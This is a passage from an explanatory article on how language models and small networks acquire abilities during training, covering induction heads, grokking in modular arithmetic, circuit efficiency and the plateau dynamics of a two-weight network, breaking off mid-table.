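2. At the final B, an induction head gives most of its weight to positions that follow an earlier B. Here that is the position of C, so the head raises the probability of C.

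The procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens are, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, could test for it with a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help. They also pointed out that the circuit needs two layers, because the induction head uses information from an earlier head.

### A narrow window early in training

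The group, at the AI company Anthropic, analysed 34 transformers at many points in their training to measure in-context learning. This means using earlier parts of a text to predict later parts better, with no change to the parameters. Their score is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model with a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th scores −0.4. A more negative score means that the extra 450 tokens help more. The subtraction removes much of the influence of the model's general skill, which affects both losses.

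Until a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, its losses on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text differed by less than 0.15. By 5 billion tokens the gap was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models was the first one or two per cent of training. The total loss showed only a small bump, where it briefly fell faster. Models with a single layer had no bump, no induction heads and very little in-context learning.

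Olsson and colleagues also compared the model's predictions from before and after the window on the opening of a Harry Potter novel. The model became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" where it had appeared before. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A new copying procedure would produce this error, which general improvement would not explain.

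The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. The group acknowledged that the models might have gained a general ability to combine layers at that moment, which would have allowed induction heads and several other mechanisms to form together. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, so events that look simultaneous could have happened at different points in training.

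### Removing heads and changing when they form

One test of what induction heads do is to remove them from a trained model. In small models built only from attention layers, this eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues call these removals by far their strongest evidence for the models they cover. The removals are the best evidence that a trained model uses the heads, but they are weaker evidence about why the ability appeared when it did, because other parts of a network can come to depend on a component that had little to do with the original improvement. Removing that component would still harm performance.

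To test the formation of the circuit, the group changed the architecture before training. In their "smeared key" models, the key at position j is a mixture of two ordinary keys:

new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. In the sequence A B C A B ?, the key at C now includes part of the key at B. A head can therefore match the final B to the position of C without a previous-token head, so one layer is enough.

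If induction causes the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models should now show the jump and deeper models should show it sooner. Both happened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, explains that this result supports a claim about how the ability develops during training, which removing heads from a single checkpoint cannot do. The result also counts against the idea that learning to combine layers caused the jump, since a one-layer model has no layers to combine.

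Olsson and colleagues still rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. Smearing makes induction easier, but it changes every head and may help in other ways. Large models may also have further mechanisms for in-context learning that the experiment doesn't reveal.

### How much of in-context learning arrives suddenly?

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, including tasks that involve more than copying. Later work supports a narrower claim. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model, leaving out the loss on every token an induction head could have predicted. This excluded 31.7 per cent of the tokens from the training signal and removed most of the training pressure to copy.

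After 5,000 training steps, an ordinary model could repeat random sequences with 93.7 per cent accuracy, while the modified model reached 13.3 per cent. A third model, which ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, reached 93.5 per cent, so the modified model's low accuracy was due to which tokens it ignored, not how many.

The modified model still learned to use examples in other ways. Şahin and colleagues gave both models 34 tasks in which the answer has to come from outside the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. The ordinary model averaged 20.6 per cent and the modified one 19.5. On some tasks, the correct answer happened to appear among the examples. When the researchers prevented this, the ordinary model fell to 15.1 per cent and the modified one scored 22.1. Both models acquired these abilities at about the same point in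 training, although only the ordinary model went through the sudden transition.

The group also recalculated the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens using only tokens that copying could not predict. On this measure, even the ordinary model improved without a jump, so the sudden change in the original score is mostly a change in copying. These results come mainly from one run of each kind, and the modified model could still copy to some extent. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the view that in-context learning in general depends on the induction transition.

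Other heads matter more for learning a task from a few examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed different types of head from 12 language models and found that performance depended mainly on "function vector" heads, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate. Many of these heads had started out as induction heads, so they speculated that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn. Induction can't be essential, though, because function vector heads also formed in Şahin and colleagues' modified model, which had fewer and weaker induction heads.

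### Smooth parts can produce a sharp whole

Even the copying ability need not contain any part that forms abruptly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on a matching task. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with labels, then repeated one of them, and the model had to predict its label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising them didn't help.

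For a long time the network got half the answers right, because it had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence but not to tell which was correct. Its accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed. Several heads in the second layer became induction heads, and their contributions added up. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and so did removing all the others. A researcher who removed heads one at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

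*Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes the sharp transition in this experiment to the combined effect of many gradually developing heads. But combining heads can't be the only cause, because Singh and colleagues also trained networks with a single active head in the second layer, and these still improved abruptly, though later in training.

Their explanation is that three smoother processes depend on each other: passing on the identity of the previous item, matching the query to it, and copying the label to the output. They illustrate this with a model in which performance depends on a product, a × b × c. If all three rise together from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.9, the product rises from 0.008 to 0.125 to 0.729. The training signal for each quantity also depends on the other two, so all three grow slowly until they are large enough to speed each other up.

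To test this explanation, the researchers supplied some parts of the circuit in finished form from the first training step. The full transition took about 200,000 iterations, but only about 75,000 when they supplied the previous-item information. When they supplied everything except copying, the loss fell smoothly, without a plateau. Matching also improved nearly smoothly when it was the only part left to learn.

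The product resembles the exact-match formula p^L, but here it affects the training loss itself, so a more lenient scoring rule would not remove the jump. The jump happens when a new mechanism is completed, although its parts developed smoothly.

### Grammar appears after a change in attention

In other cases, the internal change comes first and the ability follows. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a transformer that learns to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads come to link grammatically related words. In "the tired dog chased a ball", one head might link "tired" to "dog" and another "ball" to "chased".

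The researchers measured this structure by checking how often the heads' strongest links agreed with a grammatical analysis of the sentence. They measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". In all three random seeds, the attention structure appeared within a brief window as the loss began to fall steeply. The BLiMP score started to climb later, during the same fall. Both jumps remained under continuous measures, so strict scoring didn't create them.

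To find out whether grammar depended on the attention structure, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention to grammatical relatives)

A positive λ discourages the structure and a negative one encourages it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps.

| Training condition | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
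| Structure encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Structure discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Structure discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Training with a penalty on the structure reduced grammatical accuracy and prevented the usual sudden rise, which is good evidence that the internal change contributes to the later ability. The penalized model still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing would score 0.50, so it learned a good deal of grammar some other way. Chen and colleagues' claim that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability is therefore too strong for BLiMP as a whole. The penalty may also harm more than grammar, since the words grammatically linked to a word are often useful clues to its meaning.

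More of the structure does not mean better grammar, either. Encouraging it left the BLiMP score unchanged and made prediction much worse. The researchers also found no correlation between the amount of structure and grammatical ability across ordinary runs with different seeds.

The researchers think the structure competes with another strategy, because models penalized for using the structure had an earlier drop in loss, at around 6,000 steps. Suppressing the structure briefly seems to give the network time to learn something else useful. But when the penalty lasted too long, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never came, even after the researchers removed it.

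### Facts and the plateau before them

A mechanism can also form while performance stays the same. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The test biographies used sentences that the model had not seen for that person, so memorizing the wording was not enough.

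The model first learned general patterns in the answers, such as that a birthplace should be a city and how often each city occurred. Its loss then stayed almost flat, at the best level possible from knowing these frequencies but nothing about any individual. The length of this plateau was roughly proportional to the number of people to learn about. After the plateau, the model gradually learned individual people's birthplaces.

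During the plateau, the network was building a recall circuit. In the completed circuit, early attention gathers the parts of a name into one position, the middle layers retrieve facts associated with that name, and later attention selects the fact needed to complete the sentence. Until the last step works, errors in predicting a birthplace send only a weak training signal back to the name, so the network has trouble learning to associate the two.

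Zucchet and colleagues tested this by saving attention patterns from different points in one training run and imposing them on a new model as it trained from scratch. Patterns from after the plateau eliminated the plateau in the new model. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps made learning slower than patterns from an untrained network did, apparently because the early model attended to words like "born" and too little to the name.

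The plateau occurred at least partly because the circuit had not yet formed. The new model read the same kind of biographies but learned without the delay once it had the right attention patterns. The need to read several biographies of a person before learning anything about them may also have contributed. The later growth in knowledge is a different type of change, since the network is using a largely completed mechanism to store more facts.

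### Finding transitions that the total loss hides

Most transitions aren't visible in the total loss, because it averages over a huge variety of tokens. Researchers can track an ability they already have in mind, as Olsson and colleagues did with in-context learning, but this won't reveal abilities that nobody thought to test. Some researchers instead look for changes in general properties of the network, such as the local learning coefficient, which describes the shape of the loss around the current parameters.

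Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA that starts from individual training examples. Grouping examples whose losses fall at the same times can reveal a shared skill, but one token may depend on several skills. The method therefore also divides each change in loss among different directions in parameter space. To a first approximation, the change for an example x between two checkpoints is

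L(x; θ_new) − L(x; θ_old) ≈ Σ_b [b · ∇L(x; θ_old)] [b · (θ_new − θ_old)]

where each b is a direction of length one. The first bracket is the slope of the example's loss along that direction, and the second is how far the parameters moved along it. The researchers choose directions in which the loss surface curves strongly, add a correction for the curvature, and total the contributions over the run. They then group examples with similar curves, separately for each direction.

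One test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits of the answer by position, but it did not separate out the digits that require a carry. Only 51 per cent of tokens in the best group involved carrying, compared with 97 per cent in the best POLCA group. About 36 per cent of the POLCA groups also had a sharp change after the total loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

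In a second model, trained on English Wikipedia, the method found groups of words that shared a grammatical role. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The ordinary loss curves for these groups were smooth.

A sharp change in loss along one direction doesn't necessarily mean a sharp change in what the model can do. Suppose movement along one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.5 while movement along the others raises it by 0.4. POLCA would show a large drop along the first direction, but the token's total loss would fall by only 0.1. The purity of the best group also depends partly on how many groups there are to choose from, and POLCA produces a new set for every direction. The method is good at suggesting where a skill might have formed, but showing that a mechanism for the skill appeared would still require finding the components responsible and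 intervening on them. Kangaslahti and colleagues used only three-layer models, and the calculation needs closely spaced checkpoints, which take up a lot of storage for large models.

### Do transitions happen at the same time in every run?

If training tends to build the same mechanisms in the same order, separate runs should change at similar times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Pythia, a family of openly available language models, by comparing ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

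Across sizes and seeds, the models began to answer better than chance at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Most measures of linguistic information in the networks levelled off by about step 10,000. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers. Both were at the largest size, and in both the loss suddenly spiked and performance dropped.

Step 1,000 is close to the start of the window that Olsson and colleagues found, and van der Wal and colleagues connect the two. But they didn't measure induction heads in these runs, and the checkpoints are too far apart for a close comparison. Each step used about 2.1 million tokens, so the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens runs from roughly step 1,190 to step 2,380. Pythia has one saved checkpoint in that range, at step 2,000, and the researchers didn't test accuracy between steps 1,000 and 3,000. Two seeds could have formed induction heads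 a billion tokens apart without these results showing it.

The timing of single abilities is much less consistent. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the same runs but tested one prompt at a time, such as continuing a repeated string of digits. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, at widely different points in training for different seeds. Some small models never learned to continue the digits, while all those with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned sooner on average.

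These results are compatible with the consistent timing of the benchmark scores. An average over thousands of questions can begin to rise at the same time in every run even if the runs learn to answer particular questions at different times. The PolyPythias data support this reading. From about step 10,000, two models of the same size trained with different seeds had similar overall accuracy, but their agreement on individual answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

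Baherwani and colleagues also inserted the attention patterns from just after an ability appeared into the checkpoint from just before. Changing 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model could evidently do the rest of the task once it attended to the right positions. In a repetition task, however, the right attention pattern directly identifies the answer, so the inserted patterns supply a large part of the solution.

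Language models learn in a similar broad order, even when they don't use standard attention. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 checkpoints from transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. As training went on, the models' predictions reflected the statistics of increasingly long word sequences. Word frequency, short-sequence statistics and similarity of meaning to the context explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in predictions. Since the phases were the same across architectures, they probably depend more on the statistics of text than on any particular circuit.

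### New mechanisms and faster improvement

The induction transition in small models produces a new mechanism by the standard of intervention. The models acquire a copying procedure that works on arbitrary tokens, and changing when the circuit can form changes when the ability appears. The recall circuit also meets this standard, although its formation barely shows in the model's performance. The attention structure in BERT is new and helps the model handle grammar, but the model can get many of the same answers in other ways.

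The evidence so far shows only that improvement sped up, both in the carrying skill and in Pythia's scores after step 1,000. New circuits may well have caused both changes. Van der Wal and colleagues say that connecting the Pythia transitions to particular circuits may require experiments that intervene during training.

A model may also stop using a mechanism that researchers found at an earlier checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes cases in which different heads take over the same procedure and the ability persists, and others in which in-context learning appears and then fades while training loss is still falling. Nearly all the evidence that internal changes come before new abilities is retrospective, because researchers worked out the finished mechanism and then searched older checkpoints for its beginnings.

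## Why can a network begin to generalise long after it has fitted its training data?

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported delayed generalisation, or grokking, in small transformers that learned arithmetic tables. Other researchers have since worked out the algorithm that some of these networks learn, so they can trace in unusual detail how it forms during training.

### Learning from half a table

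Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, for example, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Power and colleagues mostly used the modulus 97. They represented each number by an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols did not show that 6 comes after 5, and the network had to learn such facts from the equations. They trained a two-layer transformer on part of a table of equations and tested it on the rest.

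In the best-known run from "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets", the network trained on half of the 9,312 equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 gradient steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only towards step 1,000,000. The loss on the unseen equations rose between about steps 100 and 100,000. Developers usually take such a rise as a sign of overfitting and a reason to stop training.

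This run shows late generalisation more clearly than sudden generalisation. Graphs of grokking usually have a logarithmic time axis, which gives every tenfold increase in steps the same width. On a linear axis ending at step 1,000,000, the steps after 100,000 would fill nine-tenths of the graph.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When the network was trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table for combining permutations of five objects, removing 1 per cent of the data made generalisation take 40 to 50 per cent longer. With more data, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised within the allotted time, even with 95 per cent of the table.

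### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They then examined its parameters and found that it had learned to add by representing numbers as angles on a circle.

Take 100 + 30, which is 130, or 17 modulo 113. At a frequency k, the number a corresponds to k × a/113 of a full turn. With k = 14, the calculation goes like this:

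1. The network converts each input into the sine and cosine of its angle. Ignoring whole turns, 100 is at 140 degrees and 30 is at 258 degrees.
2. It adds the angles by means of the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and a similar one for the sine. Here the cosine is (−0.77)(−0.21) − (0.64)(−0.98), or about 0.79. The resulting angle is 398 degrees, which is the same direction as 38 degrees.
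3. It compares this direction with that of every possible answer. The number 17 is also at 38 degrees, so it gets the highest score.

The remainder needs no separate step, because any multiple of 113 corresponds to a whole number of turns. But one frequency leaves some wrong answers almost level with the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies:

score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

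The trained network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, as they roughly do in the real network, three of the possible answers to 100 + 30 score as follows.

| Possible answer | Score from frequency 14 alone | Total from all five |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14, the answer 25 is nearly indistinguishable from 17. The other frequencies separate them, because the five waves peak together only at the correct answer.

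Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by intervening on the network. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly raised the loss, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. The final layer reads the result through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give. This is stronger evidence of a new mechanism than exists for most circuits in language models, because the researchers could write down the whole algorithm.

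Other networks may solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a different circuit. The frequencies also vary with the random seed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes their emergence to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features with favourable starting values come to dominate the others.

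### The circuit grows before the test score moves

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities computed from a network's internals that track a mechanism as it forms:

- Restricted loss is the loss when the researchers keep the five key frequencies in the output and delete the others. It falls as the rotation circuit improves.
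- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when they delete only the five key frequencies. It rises as the network comes to depend on the rotation circuit instead of memorised answers.

The researchers used the whole training set for every gradient step, so each epoch, or pass through the data, was one step. They divided the run into three stages.

| Stage | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
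|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the training and test losses barely changed while the rotation circuit that would later solve the task was forming. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the test score did not improve during this time because the memorised solution was still adding noise to the answers for unseen sums. The network begins to generalise when the rotation circuit can compete with the memorised solution.

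Gradual changes inside a network can produce a late switch in its answer. Suppose that on some unseen sum the rotation circuit adds 1 point to the right answer while the memorising parts add 8 to a wrong one. Later the circuit adds 3 and the memorising parts add 6, and the network still gives the wrong answer. Once the circuit adds 6 and the memorising parts add 4, the network gives the right one. If the answers to many unseen sums switch at about the same time, accuracy on those sums jumps.

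Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking happens because the circuit gradually strengthens and memorised components are then removed. This is well supported for circuit formation, but the clean-up was fairly abrupt inside the network too. The sum of squared parameters dropped sharply, and the restricted loss curve bent where grokking began. The measures also depend on hindsight, because they use the five frequencies found in the finished network.

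### Why the network replaces a solution that already works

A network with perfect training accuracy still has a reason to change, because accuracy is not what training minimises. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, base their explanation on weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large parameters:

total loss = prediction loss + (γ/2)‖θ‖²

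Here γ sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. A network that already gets every training example right can lower its prediction loss further by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger parameters, which increase the penalty. If two circuits give the same answers with the same confidence, the one with the smaller norm has the lower total loss. Varma and colleagues call that circuit more efficient.

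On this account, grokking happens when the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The network memorises first, and gradient steps then strengthen the generalising circuit and weaken the memorising one, because this lowers the total loss even though training accuracy is already perfect. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simplified simulation. When they made the network learn both circuits at the same speed, the delay disappeared. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient, the test loss never fell.

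Memorising becomes less efficient as the number of training examples grows. Suppose, for illustration, that memorising takes one unit of squared norm per example and that a general rule takes 1,000 units for any number of examples. Memorising 500 examples would then take less squared norm than the rule, but memorising 5,000 would take more. Varma and colleagues call the crossover, here 1,000 examples, the critical dataset size. They derived several predictions from it and tested them mainly on addition modulo 113.

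The researchers first trained some networks on random answers, so that these networks could only memorise. As the dataset grew, they needed a larger parameter norm to reach the same confidence, whereas networks that used the rotation algorithm did not.

Varma and colleagues also predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise, which they called "ungrokking". They trained a network on every possible pair until it made no errors, then continued training on only some of the pairs. If the remaining set was below a critical size, the network went back to memorising, and its accuracy on the other pairs fell close to zero. Accuracy dropped sharply around that size. As they had predicted, the critical size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, because changing the strength scales the penalty on both circuits by the same factor.

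Ungrokking is a form of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old skills when they train on new material. Here, however, the researchers only removed training examples. Ungrokking is the best evidence for the efficiency account because an explanation based only on the long time a network needs to find the rule would not predict that the network could lose it again.

The evidence from "semi-grokking" is weaker. Near the critical size the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might settle on a mixture of them and get only some of the unseen sums right. The theory allowed this outcome but didn't require it. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly ended this way, and one example reached 83 per cent accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the semi-grokking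 runs would also have generalised fully with more training.

### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because the network in Power and colleagues' best-known run generalised late without it. They still found it the most helpful of the techniques they compared, and it more than halved the data needed relative to most of the others. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may itself tend, more weakly, towards efficient circuits.

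Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the norm at the start of training. A network can fit a small training set at almost any norm above some minimum, but in their experiments it generalised well only within a middle range. If it starts above that range, it quickly finds a solution nearby that fits the training examples but generalises badly. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the parameters. If w₀ is the starting norm and w_c the norm at which the network generalises, the shrinking takes a time of about

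t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For a network that starts at twice the right norm, this gives 69 when γ is 0.01 and 693 when γ is 0.001. In a small test case, the time to generalise did vary inversely with γ, while the time to fit the training examples stayed the same.

Liu and colleagues also used this idea to produce grokking where it does not normally occur. They trained a network with unusually large starting parameters on 1,000 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, and it fitted the training images quickly but generalised much later. A network trained on film reviews, with starting parameters six times the normal size, fitted its training data within 100 steps and began to generalise at around step 1,000, though less sharply. Conversely, they almost eliminated grokking on arithmetic by keeping the norm small throughout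 training.

These experiments show that changing the norm can create or remove a delay, but not that a falling norm ends it. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-layer network, trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay, that grokked while its norm was rising.

Kumar and colleagues explain the delay by proposing that the network learns useful features late. It may first fit the examples by reweighting the features it happened to start with ("lazy" training), and only later change the features themselves. They controlled how lazy the training was by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant slowed feature learning and lengthened the delay, while a small one removed the delay. The same adjustment gradually eliminated the delay in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.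 Large starting parameters make training lazier too, so this account can also explain the results of Liu and colleagues.

Kumar and colleagues give the most convincing explanation of why generalisation comes late, since it applies with or without weight decay. It doesn't obviously explain ungrokking, in which a network loses the right features after learning them. Circuit efficiency explains that better, because it concerns which solution the network ends up with if trained long enough. The two accounts are compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), for example, describes weight decay as something that can trigger or speed up the move from lazy training to feature learning.

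Neither account covers every case. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression, where the model has no internal features to learn. They suggest that it can occur in any model whose search for a solution is guided by both error and complexity. Delayed generalisation alone is therefore poor evidence that a new mechanism has formed. In modular addition, the evidence for a new mechanism comes from analysis of the circuit.

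### More data can remove the delay and leave the jump

When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, training and test loss still fell sharply some way into training, but they fell together. The sudden drop is therefore separate from the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. That delay arises because a small dataset lets the network succeed for a while by memorising.

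Kumar and colleagues calculated how much training data allows grokking in a simple case, where a network learns a quadratic function of D input variables. The network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise with its starting features, but only on the order of D if it learns new ones. For 100 variables, grokking is therefore possible between roughly 100 and 10,000 examples. With fewer examples the network cannot generalise at all, and with more it can generalise without learning new features.

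The size of the network matters as well. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. To time the memorising separately, they trained small transformers on random answers, where there was no rule to find. The number of epochs depended on the fraction f of the network's storage capacity that the answers would fill:

memorising time ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f)

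This comes to about 37 epochs when the answers would fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they would fill half. A larger network therefore memorises the same table faster. On division tables, Song and Ye found that smaller networks generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise all the answers. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising.

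Larger moduli produce larger tables, which take longer to memorise. Song and Ye predicted from their results for moduli up to 139 that no size of network would grok consistently above about 168. When they tested 197 and 199, at least one of the ten seeds generalised without a delay at every network size they tried. The result covers only one family of small transformers, but it supports the view that grokking depends on the ratio of data to model size and isn't a fixed feature of learning arithmetic.

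### Does grokking happen in language-model pretraining?

Language models have far more parameters than these networks, but they also train on far more data and typically go through their pretraining corpus only about once. Nanda and colleagues' network went through its roughly 3,800 examples about 14,000 times before it had finished generalising. If each batch contains new text, the loss on that batch before the gradient step measures performance on unseen text, so the training loss can't become low long before the test loss does. Kumar and colleagues likewise argue that grokking is impossible with infinite data.

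Real corpora contain duplicates, and some facts and phrases recur thousands of times, so a language model could memorise these and only later learn a general rule behind them. But it would be learning many other things at the same time. Varma and colleagues point out that the sharp transition in modular arithmetic depends on having two distinct groups of circuits, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient, with nothing in between. They expect the circuits in a language model to vary much more widely in learning speed and efficiency, which should make any overall transition more gradual.

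Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in ten checkpoints from a nearly single-pass training run of OLMoE, an openly available mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low, and compared the timing of memorisation with results on tests of mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

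The study found "local" grokking rather than a single moment at which the model generalised. Accuracy on a group of test questions rose after the loss on a related group of training texts had levelled off, and this delay was longer for texts that the model learned late. The model's internal routing also kept changing after the loss had levelled off, and similar texts came to pass through more similar sequences of sub-networks. The similarity of these routes correlated strongly with test accuracy (coefficients of about 0.93 or more in absolute value).

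This is evidence that pretraining loss can miss useful changes inside a model, but it is weak evidence of grokking, for several reasons:

- A low, stable loss does not show that the model memorised a text. Li and colleagues note that the loss on some texts may settle before the model has trained on them at all.
- They concentrated on test questions that the model eventually answered correctly and grouped them by when this happened. A sharp rise in accuracy at that point is partly a product of the grouping.
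- The correlations come from ten checkpoints at most, and two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other.
- They fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the results may therefore not reflect pretraining alone.

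Muckatira and colleagues also criticise the lack of a proper split between training and test examples, and they devised a substitute. They trained language models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on sentence pairs from the grammar benchmark BLiMP. For each pair, they picked out the shortest phrase that contained the grammatical contrast and the context needed to judge it. If either version of the phrase occurred word for word in the training text, they called the pair "exposed". They used the other pairs as the test set.

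Six of the benchmark's datasets met the researchers' conditions, which included learning neither too fast nor too slow to measure. In five of the six, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80 per cent accuracy on exposed pairs before reaching it on unexposed ones. In at least two of three seeds for each of these five datasets, the delay was significantly longer than those from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes. The sixth dataset showed no delay. The smaller and larger models generally showed the same order.

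This is better evidence of a delay, because the researchers tested the models without fine-tuning and compared the result with chance. It still differs considerably from the grokking that Power and colleagues found. For an unexposed pair, only the exact phrase was missing from the training text, and the model may have seen the same grammatical rule many times with other words. Phrases that occur on the web also tend to contain more common words, which a model learns sooner, and random splits do not control for that. The researchers sorted the pairs by whether the phrase occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so a model could master an "exposed" pair before it had seen the phrase.

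## Why do small steps produce plateaus and sudden drops?

Even a network with only two parameters can have a long plateau and then a sudden drop in its loss. Its equations can be solved exactly, so it is the easiest example for seeing how small steps produce both. Researchers have extended the same mathematics to larger networks, but no theory yet covers all of a large transformer's training.

### A network with two weights

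Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a, then multiplies the result by a second weight b. The right answer is always s times the input, so the network is correct when ab = s. Its loss is

L = ½(s − ab)²

Under gradient descent, a changes at a rate of b(s − ab), and b changes at a rate of a(s − ab). Each rate has the other weight as a factor, so when both weights are tiny, both rates are tiny, and the network barely changes even though its answers are badly wrong.

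Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case by treating training as continuous motion, which is accurate when the learning rate is small. Time t is then the number of gradient steps multiplied by the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab changes at the rate

du/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

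The solution is an S-shaped curve, the same one that biologists use for a population that grows until it fills its habitat:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

Here u₀ is the starting value of u. The curve reaches its midpoint at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s), and the climb from 10 to 90 per cent of s takes about 2.2/s. For s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, training goes like this:

| Time | Product ab | Loss | Speed of each weight |
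|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.493 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.450 | 0.22 |
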